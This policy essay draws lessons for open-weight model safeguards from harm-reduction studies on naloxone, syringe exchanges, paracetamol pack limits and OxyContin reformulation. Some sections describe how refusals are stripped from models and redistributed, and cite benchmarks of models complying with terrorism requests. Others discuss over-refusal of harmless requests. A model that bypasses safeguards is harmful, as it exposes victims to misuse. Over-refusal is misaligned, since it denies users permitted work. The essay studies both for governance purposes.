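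Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations*, replied that a law with no effect on supply should produce an estimate near zero, so the increases they found suggest that the laws had some effect. They also tried other dates for the laws in five states and accounted for the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and their results barely changed. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out some other change that coincided with the laws.

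Other economists reached different conclusions about naloxone laws. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) found that opioid deaths were 9–11% lower after states adopted the laws, with no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. It used yearly state figures up to 2014. Doleac and Mukherjee used monthly city and county figures and included 2015, which they considered important because most states passed their laws in 2014 or later. *Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) found that the laws alone did not reduce deaths, but that deaths from some opioids fell once an easy-to-use nasal spray became available.

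The most damaging reply is Alexeev's *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (2026). Alexeev tried to reproduce the published version of the study and reported that the origin of the Google data couldn't be verified, some dates for the laws were wrong and the statistical tests were invalid. Fifteen states lacked emergency data for some periods, and figures for ten states didn't match the original, according to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids.

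The increase in emergency visits, which was central to the case that naloxone encourages riskier drug use, now looks doubtful. But Alexeev's result doesn't show that naloxone access laws save lives. The laws may do little until people carry naloxone and can use it easily. Doleac and Mukherjee had become more cautious by 2022. In *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, they reported "no net measurable reduction" in deaths but described naloxone's role in harm reduction as clear and important.

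### Needle exchanges and overdose deaths

Clean needles prevent infections but not overdoses, so if an exchange leads people to inject more, HIV could fall while overdose deaths rise. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, found this pattern in the United States by comparing changes in 79 counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with changes in counties that had no exchange.

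In counties that opened syringe exchanges, new HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, or about one case per county per year, but opioid deaths rose by 21.6%, or two to three per county per year. The increase in deaths was largest in rural counties and in those whose exchanges opened after fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, reached the country. Packham suggests that exchanges may make injecting cheaper and introduce users to one another and to stronger drugs.

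The estimate for deaths held up well when Packham varied the method. It was positive in all 105 alternative analyses and statistically significant in 76. The two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the exchanges opened, and there was no matching rise in deaths from alcohol or traffic accidents. The HIV estimate was less secure because about three-quarters of the yearly county figures were withheld from the public data for having small counts, and Packham could obtain complete records from only 34 states.

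Stacey McKenna of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports harm reduction, argues that the exchanges may have been a response to the deaths. Fentanyl reached some places years before others. If local health workers noticed it early and pushed for an exchange, deaths would rise after the exchange opened even if it did no harm. Packham allowed for statewide changes in a given year, but that doesn't capture fentanyl arriving in one county before its neighbour.

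McKenna raises two further problems with Packham's data. It left out exchanges that had closed before 2017 unless other maps showed them, so the sample may overrepresent places where the need was greatest. It also didn't show which exchanges supplied naloxone, and an exchange that only handed out needles could have done little to prevent overdoses.

McKenna explains how the result could be wrong but doesn't reanalyze the data, so it is unclear whether the exchanges caused any of the additional deaths. If they did, the break-even condition explains why. Clean needles don't lower the risk of overdose per injection, so any increase in injecting adds deaths.

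### What carries over to software

The evidence on coverage applies to software most directly. A sterile syringe protects someone only during the injections they use it for, and a safeguard in an open-weight model protects people only when they give a risky task to a copy that still has it. Like the North American visit counts, download figures don't measure coverage. A developer would learn more by estimating the share of risky tasks that the safeguard covers, even if the estimate must come from surveys or volunteers.

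Ease of use also affects coverage. The nasal spray seems to have increased coverage in a way that the laws alone did not, which supports the case for low-threshold safeguards in a model.

The case for combining measures also applies to AI models, provided that the measures work in different ways. Needles and methadone work differently, and people can have one without the other. Two safeguards protect a model less than they appear to if a single change to the weights removes both. The second safeguard should also cover harms that the first does not. Packham's study illustrates this need whether or not its estimate is right, since an exchange that supplies naloxone as well as needles is better prepared for any increase in injecting.

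People often accept protection that makes what they already want to do safer. After Maryland made naloxone easier to obtain in 2015, a Baltimore programme went from distributing about 42 kits a month to 769, according to figures cited by Doleac and Mukherjee. Some of that growth reflects greater supply, but people did take the kits. By contrast, only 1% of clients at a needle exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, accepted a referral for drug treatment. Packham notes that some may have been unable to afford treatment or find a place, so the figure doesn't prove that they didn't want it.

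The public-health record gives some reason to expect that people who use a model for health questions or everyday work will keep a safeguard that helps them. None of the studies tested whether someone who wants to hurt others will accept a measure that protects the victims, so they give no reason to expect that a fraudster will keep a safeguard.

Some of the benefits depend on personal contact, which a file of weights can't provide. Agonist treatment requires a prescriber and a steady supply of medicine. A supervised site works because staff can see that someone has stopped breathing. Harm reduction workers in North Carolina, writing in Public Health Post's *Is There a Risk to Naloxone?*, say that people who use such services are five times more likely to enter treatment, partly because they can talk there without being judged. People who seek out these services may already be more ready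 for treatment, but the workers' explanation is plausible. A model can give someone a clinic's phone number, but it can't go with them or notice a month later that they have stopped coming.

Needles depend less on this contact. Some countries distribute them through pharmacies and dispensing machines, and in one review covered by Tonin and colleagues, people who used pharmacy programmes had about half the odds of sharing equipment. The sterile needle is therefore a better precedent than the supervised site for a safeguard in a downloaded model. A hosted model is more like the site, because the company running it can see some emergencies as they happen and intervene.

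## Default refusals as a barrier that can be bypassed

A refusal blocks something the user wants, whereas a clean needle makes something the user already wants to do safer. Anyone who dislikes the refusal can switch to a model with its refusals removed. A refusal can still do some good through friction, which is effort, delay or cost that makes an act less likely without making it impossible. Friction can stop people who act on impulse, haven't thought about what they are doing or lack the skill to get past it, but it does little to stop someone who is determined and able.

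### Smaller packs of painkillers

The best-studied barrier of this kind is a limit on how much paracetamol people can buy at once. In September 1998 the UK restricted packs to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. A determined person could still get more, but many people who had taken overdoses said they had acted on impulse and used what was in the house, so smaller packs would leave fewer tablets there.

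Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, compared paracetamol deaths in England and Wales after the law with the number expected from the earlier trend. Over about 11 years, there were 765 fewer suicides and deaths of undetermined intent than expected, a reduction of 43%. The reduction was 36% on the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have kept rising without the law.

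Most of the benefit seems to have come from smaller overdoses. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (2004) found that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years after the law. At the Oxford hospital that Gunnell and colleagues monitored, non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards. But hospital admissions fell by 11–31% in five of six UK studies, according to Steeg, Ledden and colleagues' *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews. In the formula for total harm, the limit lowered harm per use and may also have lowered the number of uses.

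Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in paracetamol deaths the law caused. Deaths fell from an average of 212 a year to 154, according to *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007). The study that produced those figures, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (2007), compared them with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the law was responsible. In the later and longer study, deaths from other drugs fell by only 25%, without the sudden drop that paracetamol deaths showed in 1998. But that drop disappears if the analysis starts nine months earlier, when manufacturers began changing the packs, and Scottish studies found no effect on deaths. The law probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 765.

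Gunnell and colleagues also report interviews with 60 patients who had taken more than one shop-sized pack. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking of taking an overdose, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Just over half already had tablets at home. Nine knew about the limit and got round it. Almost 90% said they would have taken an overdose even if the packs had been smaller.

That last answer is weaker evidence against the limit than it sounds, because the researchers could interview only people whom the limit had failed to stop, and they deliberately chose those who had taken larger amounts. A survey of people who use models with the safeguards removed would have the same bias, and would probably make refusals look useless.

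People who get past the limit also differ from the rest. In *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (2024), 77% of patients had used tablets already in the home. Those who had bought tablets for the overdose had stronger suicidal intent and took considerably more.

A stricter limit did not clearly help. In 2001 Ireland limited packs in ordinary shops to 12 tablets, fewer than in England. Between 2002 and 2007 overdoses in Ireland were still about as large as in England, because people used more packs.

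### Child-resistant caps and the seat-belt interlock

The United States began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and prescription medicines in the early 1970s. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission estimates that these caps have saved about 700 children. They cut deaths among children under five by up to 0.88 per million for aspirin and 1.27 per million for prescription medicines, after allowing for changes in consumption and the general decline in fatal accidents. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency, estimated in 1996 that the caps had reduced child deaths from prescription medicines by up to 45%.

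The economist Kip Viscusi argued in the 1980s that the caps lulled parents into carelessness. He found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings and an alarming rise in poisonings from other painkillers after 1972. Some parents might have left the awkward caps off, and others might have kept the bottles within reach because they seemed safe. This would be risk compensation. The fall in aspirin deaths counts against the claim that the caps achieved nothing, but deaths and poisonings could have moved in different directions. CPSC's estimates also don't cover the unregulated medicines, where Viscusi thought the carelessness had spread.

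A child-resistant cap works because a small child lacks the skill to open it, so it gives no protection once an adult opens the bottle and leaves it open. Among child poisonings described by CDC, the US public health agency, 18% involved a cap that nobody had resecured and 25% involved medicine that someone had moved to another container, so the child needed no skill to get the medicine.

The seat-belt interlock failed for another reason. American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Many drivers disconnected the device, or buckled the belt behind them and left it there. In October 1974 Congress barred the government from requiring interlocks.

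The pack limit bothers few people, since hardly anyone needs more paracetamol at once than it allows. The interlock got in every driver's way on every trip, so even careful drivers had a reason to learn how to bypass it. Refusals that block ordinary requests create the same problem and are one reason people look for models with the safeguards removed.

### What a refusal can stop

Suppose someone is furious with a former partner and asks a model on their laptop how to get into the partner's email. If the model refuses, the person could still find one without safeguards, but they would have to search for it, choose a version that runs on the laptop and wait for several gigabytes to download. By then they may have calmed down. A refusal can also help a shop owner who asks for a marketing trick without realising that it is illegal, and it may stop a teenager who wants to write malware but doesn't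 know how to begin.

A shopper meets a pack limit at every purchase, but a person who downloads a stripped model has removed the barrier of refusals for good. If our furious person had downloaded one months earlier to write crime fiction, it would be there when they lost their temper, like tablets already in the cupboard. So it matters how many people keep a stripped model for harmless reasons, as well as how many look for one to do harm.

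Models also comply with many harmful requests while their safeguards are still in place. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models fully refused in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they warned about the danger but supplied the content anyway. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in some other areas, such as operational security. Compliance rose from 17% when the stated purpose was to cause harm to 42% when it was research. Two of the 27 models were versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

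The benchmark measures models' answers, not what people do after getting them. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question or try a search engine, so the share of people stopped could be well below 57%. It could also be higher for people who act on impulse, because the benchmark's harmful requests were all deliberate. There seems to be no before-and-after study for refusals like the studies on paracetamol, so any figure for the share of people refusals stop is a guess.

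### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, 100 people would misuse a particular open-weight model. Thirty of them obtain a copy with the refusals removed. The other 70 use the original, and its refusals stop half of them, which is 35 of the 100.

Suppose 100 people want to use a model to cause harm, 30 of them find a stripped model, and refusals stop half of the other 70. If all 100 would have done equal damage, refusals prevent 35% of the harm. But the people who take the trouble to find a stripped model are likely to be more determined, and they may do more damage. If those 30 would cause 90% of the harm, the other 70 would cause 10%, and stopping half of them prevents 5%.

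In general, if refusals stop a fraction *s* of the people who keep the original model, and people with stripped copies account for a fraction *h* of the harm, then:

**Share of harm prevented = *s* × (1 − *h*)**

This assumes that the people refusals stop would have done as much harm, on average, as the other users of the original model. If refusals mostly stop the least dangerous users, the benefit is even smaller.

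| Share of harm from the 30 people with stripped copies | Misusers stopped | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 35% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% | 5% |
| 99% | 35% | 0.5% |

A developer who counts only the people stopped would report the same success in every row. In the 90% row, each person with a stripped copy does 21 times as much harm as each of the others. That seems unlikely for a nuisance such as crude abusive messages, but it is quite plausible for fraud, where a professional may have hundreds of victims and an amateur one or none.

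In the 90% case, better refusals would prevent only 10% of the harm even if they stopped all 70 people who kept the original model. The developer would have more to gain from measures that affect the other 30.

The benefit also shrinks as stripped models become easier to get. If another 30 people switch to stripped copies, and they are typical of the 70 who had been using the original, refusals stop 20 people instead of 35 and prevent just under 3% of the harm.

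Preventing 5% of the harm can still be worthwhile, because refusals are easy for a developer to include and 5% of 10,000 frauds is 500. But a 5% reduction is far too little to justify releasing a model that the developer would otherwise have kept private. An increase of just over 5% in the remaining harm would cancel the gain under the break-even condition, and a more capable model could easily cause that.

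### One person strips the model and everyone else downloads it

Most users never have to remove refusals themselves, because one person can do it and post the modified model. For these users, the barrier is finding a copy that runs on their computer.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models stripped of their safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 further versions, an average of 2.4 each, mostly by compressing the files so that they run on ordinary computers. About 41% of the stripped models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

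At least 1,055 people or groups had produced stripped models, and 61% of them had published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts doing 52% of it. Others made about 1,800 repackaged versions of one producer's 192 models. Few producers repackaged their own models, so someone who could strip a model didn't need to know how to make it convenient to use, or even care whether anyone used it.

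Production of stripped models grew quickly once software automated the work. People published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The automated method accounted for 54% of new stripped models in early 2026, so output by other methods had apparently grown as well. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The need for skill had limited supply, though not use, and automation largely removed that limit.

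10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended a stripped model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total.

These figures cover what is available, not how much people use it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each, and a star means only that another user was interested. An AI model did the classifying in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The counts are of Hugging Face pages, so the same underlying model can be counted more than once. But the search also left out private projects and several other sites, including Chinese ones.

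### How many people choose a stripped model

The worked example assumed that 30% of would-be misusers obtain a stripped model. Nobody seems to have published a real figure for misusers or for users in general.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts don't measure how much the models are used, since many of them may have few users and nobody can observe private use.

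Download counts don't show what share of users run models with the safeguards removed. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a blog post for the AI security company Alice, refers to millions of downloads of such models. Calculating a share would also require download counts for the unaltered models. Downloads also don't equal users, since one person may download several versions and automated systems may download the same file repeatedly.

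Models labelled "uncensored" can also include ones that never had safeguards to remove. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had each passed a million downloads. The most popular, with more than 19 million, was an early Mistral model released without such safeguards. Many of the people who downloaded it may have wanted a starting point for their own fine-tuning, so those downloads can't show how many people chose to get rid of refusals.

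Hosting sites could improve on this by publishing download counts for particular models alongside those for their stripped versions. An anonymous survey of people who run models at home could measure how many have ever installed a stripped one and record their reasons. Neither would measure how much of the harm comes from stripped models, which matters more in the worked example than the number of people who have them.

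### Hosting sites and registries

Most users of stripped models depend on someone else's upload, so the sites that host these uploads can make the models harder to get. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms of service, Hugging Face can remove any content at its sole discretion, and its terms specify no notice or appeal.

In practice, Hugging Face leaves up models stripped of their safeguards. Lin and colleagues consider these models a breach of its content policy, but say the company doesn't screen for them and acts only when users report something. The 6,000 models that NPR counted in May 2026 were openly listed.

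Hugging Face's record with more obvious breaches is mixed. Its policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) found dozens of image models on the site for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. The company took some tools down. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) found many others, and most of the users the outlet had identified earlier still had accounts.

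A ban on one site can also send material to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). Language models stripped of their safeguards have already spread across sites without a ban. Of those Lin and colleagues had identified, 33% also appeared across five other leading platforms. One of the three big repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 models after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies are still circulating.

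Removal therefore won't make stripped models unavailable, but it might make them less convenient, and convenience seems to matter a great deal. 10a Labs found that people were creating about 30 applications a month with stripped models in mid-2024 and 140–188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before automation increased the supply of models. It coincided with improvements to a registry, a catalogue from which a developer can install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offers it by default.

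This is the closest thing to evidence on whether making stripped models harder to get reduces their use. Even people who want a model without refusals tend to take whichever is easiest to install. The timing could be a coincidence, since interest in running all kinds of models at home may also have been growing. But it suggests that a registry could reduce casual use by leaving stripped models out of its default catalogue, and that a hosting site could do the same by keeping them out of ordinary search results, although people who knew what they were looking for would still find them.

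Such measures would also affect legitimate users. Security researchers use stripped models, and NPR reports that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. An extra step would burden these users less than a ban. People would also try to get around either measure. The developer of one program for removing refusals told NPR they were working to keep the program accessible if hosting sites take down stripped models. Others could replace the three main repackagers, though they would need to build similar systems for handling requests and converting files.

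### Licence terms

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the licence, but many don't. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had licences restricting their use, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from models whose licences permit any use.

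A separate use policy may not limit how people use a model released under an open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the widely used Apache 2.0 licence grants such broad rights that developers cannot legally limit later use. OpenAI released gpt-oss under this licence with a separate usage policy.

Where restrictions do exist, they tend to disappear as people build on the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found that licences usually drift towards more permissive terms. This happens even though some licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, require anyone who passes on an altered version to include a copy of the agreement.

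Licence restrictions are lost more often when developers put a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into GitHub projects and found that 35.5% of the links between a model and an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined licences written for AI models, which often prohibit uses such as surveillance, and found that they were kept in only 4.2% of the links. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence of this kind, and 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence had dropped StarCoder's.

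These studies compared licence labels, so they show that the restrictions were missing from later labels, not that anyone broke them. A programmer who labels an application "Apache 2.0" may be thinking only of their own code, and the model's original terms may still legally apply. The follow-up study also covers only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Still, a person who installs one of the 314 applications gets no sign from its licence that the model came with prohibited uses, so the licence can't prompt even a careful user to stop and think.

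The licence terms also don't seem to deter people who mean to break them. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the openly available models behind a set of uncensored web applications were being used in breach of their licences.

A licence is more useful against a company than against an anonymous user, because a company can be identified and has customers and money to lose. A licence can also give a hosting site a clear reason to take down material that breaches it. But this only works if the developer put the relevant restriction in the licence. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned a version of a Mistral model with the safeguards removed and sells access to it. Mistral's open-source licences don't limit how its models are used, so the service probably hasn't breached them.

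## Safeguards that push users to something worse

A safeguard can reduce the misuse of one product and still increase total harm if the people it turns away choose something more dangerous. This move to another product or source is called substitution.

Suppose 100 people misuse a painkiller, and its maker changes the pill to make misuse harder. Fifty people carry on as before, 30 stop and 20 switch to another drug. If that drug is equally dangerous, total harm falls by 30%. If it is two and a half times as dangerous, total harm stays the same, because the 20 who switched suffer as much harm as the 50 who gave up the pill used to. If it is more dangerous than that, total harm rises.

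In general, a safeguard that drives users away reduces total harm only if the fraction of those users who switch to an alternative, multiplied by the ratio of the alternative's danger to the original's, is less than 1.

| Share of leavers who switch | Relative danger at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

A fall in misuse of the original product is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has worked. The calculation also leaves out future users. Some people may never start because the product has become less attractive, while others may start on the alternative because its market has grown.

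### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, that Purdue Pharma introduced in the United States in 1996. Each pill released its dose over 12 hours, but people could get the whole dose at once by crushing it. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original pill with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. People could still misuse the new pills by swallowing too many, but national surveys found that OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

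*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) cites a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment programmes. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped taking drugs altogether, though a survey of people in treatment would miss anyone who had stopped without help.

Alpert and colleagues estimated the effect on deaths by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

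Until 2010, heroin death rates were similar in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, and followed similar trends. They then rose more in the high-misuse states. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a fall in misuse that was 0.8 points larger. Dividing the two gives 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of misuse removed, or roughly three more deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

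Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation of OxyContin caused as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. They found no reduction in overdose deaths from all drugs combined, but that estimate was imprecise.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested which month was the most likely turning point in each set of national figures. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar downturn, so a general crackdown on painkillers is a less likely explanation.

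They also divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone sales and heroin deaths had been high or low before the change, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths rose fastest in states that were high on both measures, and there the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew slightly faster than before. In the other three groups it grew more slowly. The pill may therefore have led to more deaths where heroin was plentiful, even if it saved lives where heroin was scarce.

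Evans and colleagues concluded that, nationwide, a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the combined trend in heroin and opioid deaths could have changed without their test detecting it.

### Later evidence on OxyContin

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) followed the states until 2017 and found that those with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, and from cocaine taken with or contaminated by synthetic opioids. Powell and Pacula suggest that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and that suppliers met the demand with cheaper and deadlier drugs.

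Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, which would mean it had more than doubled the death rate by then. The 2017 figure again relies on an imaginary country without OxyContin misuse. It also implies that overdose deaths would have fallen after 2010 if Purdue had not reformulated the pill, and they acknowledge that this may come from extrapolating too far.

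The main challenge to all three studies concerns generic oxycodone, which other companies sold without protection against crushing. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) uses detailed sales records made public through a court case. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. The paper estimates that generic pills replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse.

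Zhang and Guth found that heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone had been common, whether or not OxyContin had been. When they left generic oxycodone out of their calculations, they got the same results as the earlier studies. They conclude that reformulating OxyContin had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids. Alpert's team had found that misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, but that measure combines generic oxycodone with many other drugs, so it doesn't rule out Zhang and Guth's explanation.

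Some OxyContin users may have switched to another prescription opioid before moving to heroin. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that users also moved to Opana ER, a similar drug. Its maker reformulated it 18 months after OxyContin's reformulation, and another wave of people then switched to heroin.

The best argument for reformulating OxyContin is that it may have kept people from starting to misuse it. According to *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, the number of people aged 12 to 21 who began misusing OxyContin halved between 2010 and 2012, but the number who began misusing other prescription opioids did not fall similarly. However, Powell and Pacula found that first-time admissions for opioid treatment rose faster in the states where the reformulation should have had the most effect. Pain patients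 may have benefited only briefly. In *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018*, patients who started on opioids designed to resist misuse had a 42% lower risk of developing opioid use disorder in the first six weeks, but the difference then disappeared.

In 2020, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, said they could not separate the effect of the revamped OxyContin pill from the effects of police action against corrupt clinics and the arrival of illegal opioids, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). The evidence that people switched to other drugs is still strong. Researchers disagree about which drugs they switched to and whether more of them died as a result, but none of these studies shows a clear fall in total deaths.

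### When a model refuses harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a test of 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. With its standard instructions, Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test, found that models refusing more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

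Both tests use questions chosen to provoke mistakes, so people would see far fewer refusals in everyday use. The results are also from old models, so a developer releasing a model in late 2026 would need to test that model, preferably on the kinds of requests its users make.

Over-refusal gives ordinary users a reason to look for a model with its safeguards removed. Suppose a nurse is writing a lesson about overdoses and her model won't discuss lethal amounts. She downloads a modified version to get past that one mistaken refusal, but the new version rarely refuses anything. It stays on the family computer, where her teenage son can use it to get answers that the original model would have rightly refused to give.

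The replacement sometimes still refuses requests. A 2025 survey cited by 10a Labs found that 8,608 models advertised as uncensored complied with 74% of unsafe requests. But users can't easily tell which refusals remain.

Nobody seems to have published a good survey of why people use stripped models, so how often over-refusal leads people to them is conjecture. 10a Labs sorted the applications it found by purpose, which provides indirect evidence. Cybersecurity tools made up 16% of them, and about 6% were for erotic role-play or stories. Another 16% were for processing documents, which usually has no obvious need for a model without refusals. Their developers may have wanted to prevent unexpected refusals from interrupting automated jobs, or they may simply have taken the model that was easiest to install.

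In the earlier example, refusals that stop half of the misusers who keep the original model prevent 35% of the harm if all misusers are equally dangerous. A stricter model that stops 60% of them would prevent 42% if nobody switched to stripped copies. If enough people switched to raise the stripped copies' share of the harm from 30% to about 42%, the stricter model would still prevent only 35%, and the developer would have annoyed its users without reducing harm any further.

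That much movement may be unlikely, because most people who leave over a mistaken refusal don't intend any harm. They could still add to harm indirectly by increasing demand. In Powell and Pacula's account of the drug market, new customers gave suppliers a reason to expand and change what they sold. One of the largest repackagers of stripped models takes public requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. If novelists and nurses add to this demand, they may make stripped models more convenient for fraudsters too, though nobody has tested this.

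An open-weight developer has less control over substitution than Purdue had. Purdue could withdraw the original pill, which accounted for less than 1% of OxyContin prescriptions by December 2011, but people who dislike a stricter version of an open-weight model can go back to the old one. That is less dangerous than switching to a stripped model, but it means the new refusals protect fewer people. Like Purdue, the developer also supplies only part of the market, so making one model stricter will do little to reduce determined misuse while others of similar ability remain available.

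As the results from the four groups of states suggest, a refusal is more likely to reduce harm when a substitute is hard to find, so a developer should consider what users can already install before making a model stricter. The developer should also treat refusals of harmless requests as a safety problem, not just an inconvenience. A model can often give a safer answer instead of refusing, which gives the user less reason to leave.

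### Safeguards that injure people who bypass them

The new OxyContin pill was meant to make crushing ineffective. Other safeguards make bypassing them dangerous, either by design or as a side effect.

During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, the United States banned the sale of alcoholic drinks, but factories still needed alcohol. The government required manufacturers to make industrial alcohol undrinkable, often by adding methanol, which can blind or kill. Bootleggers stole the alcohol, tried to purify it and sold it as liquor. The government responded by ordering more poisonous formulas, which came into use in 1927.

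Supporters of the US government's programme of poisoning industrial alcohol during Prohibition argued that anyone who drank it was choosing to take the risk. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, replied that the government knew people were still drinking and was morally responsible for the deaths. He pointed out that the victims were mainly people too poor to buy better liquor. In *The Chemist's War* (2010), the science writer Deborah Blum reports estimates that the programme had killed at least 10,000 people by the end of Prohibition. The estimates are uncertain because illegal liquor could also be poisonous for other reasons.

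The poison added to industrial alcohol often injured people other than those who tried to remove it. Bootleggers removed it incompletely, and customers who didn't know where their drinks came from went blind. Most people who use models with the safeguards removed download them ready-made, so a penalty for tampering built into the weights would also fall mostly on people who had never tampered with them.

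Painkillers that combine an opioid with paracetamol, such as Vicodin and Percocet, are a less deliberate case. The paracetamol is included to relieve pain, but large doses damage the liver. People who take many pills for the opioid also get a dangerous amount of paracetamol, as do patients in severe pain who take more than prescribed. Many people have injured their livers this way, so the threat of liver damage does not reliably deter overuse.

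In 2011 the FDA asked manufacturers to limit the paracetamol in prescription opioid pills to 325 milligrams per pill, to make them less harmful to people who took too many, including those misusing them. Orandi and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 that hospital admissions involving both paracetamol and opioid poisoning fell from 12.2 to 4.4 per 100,000 admissions by the end of 2019. Doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids for much of that period, so the limit may not explain the whole fall.

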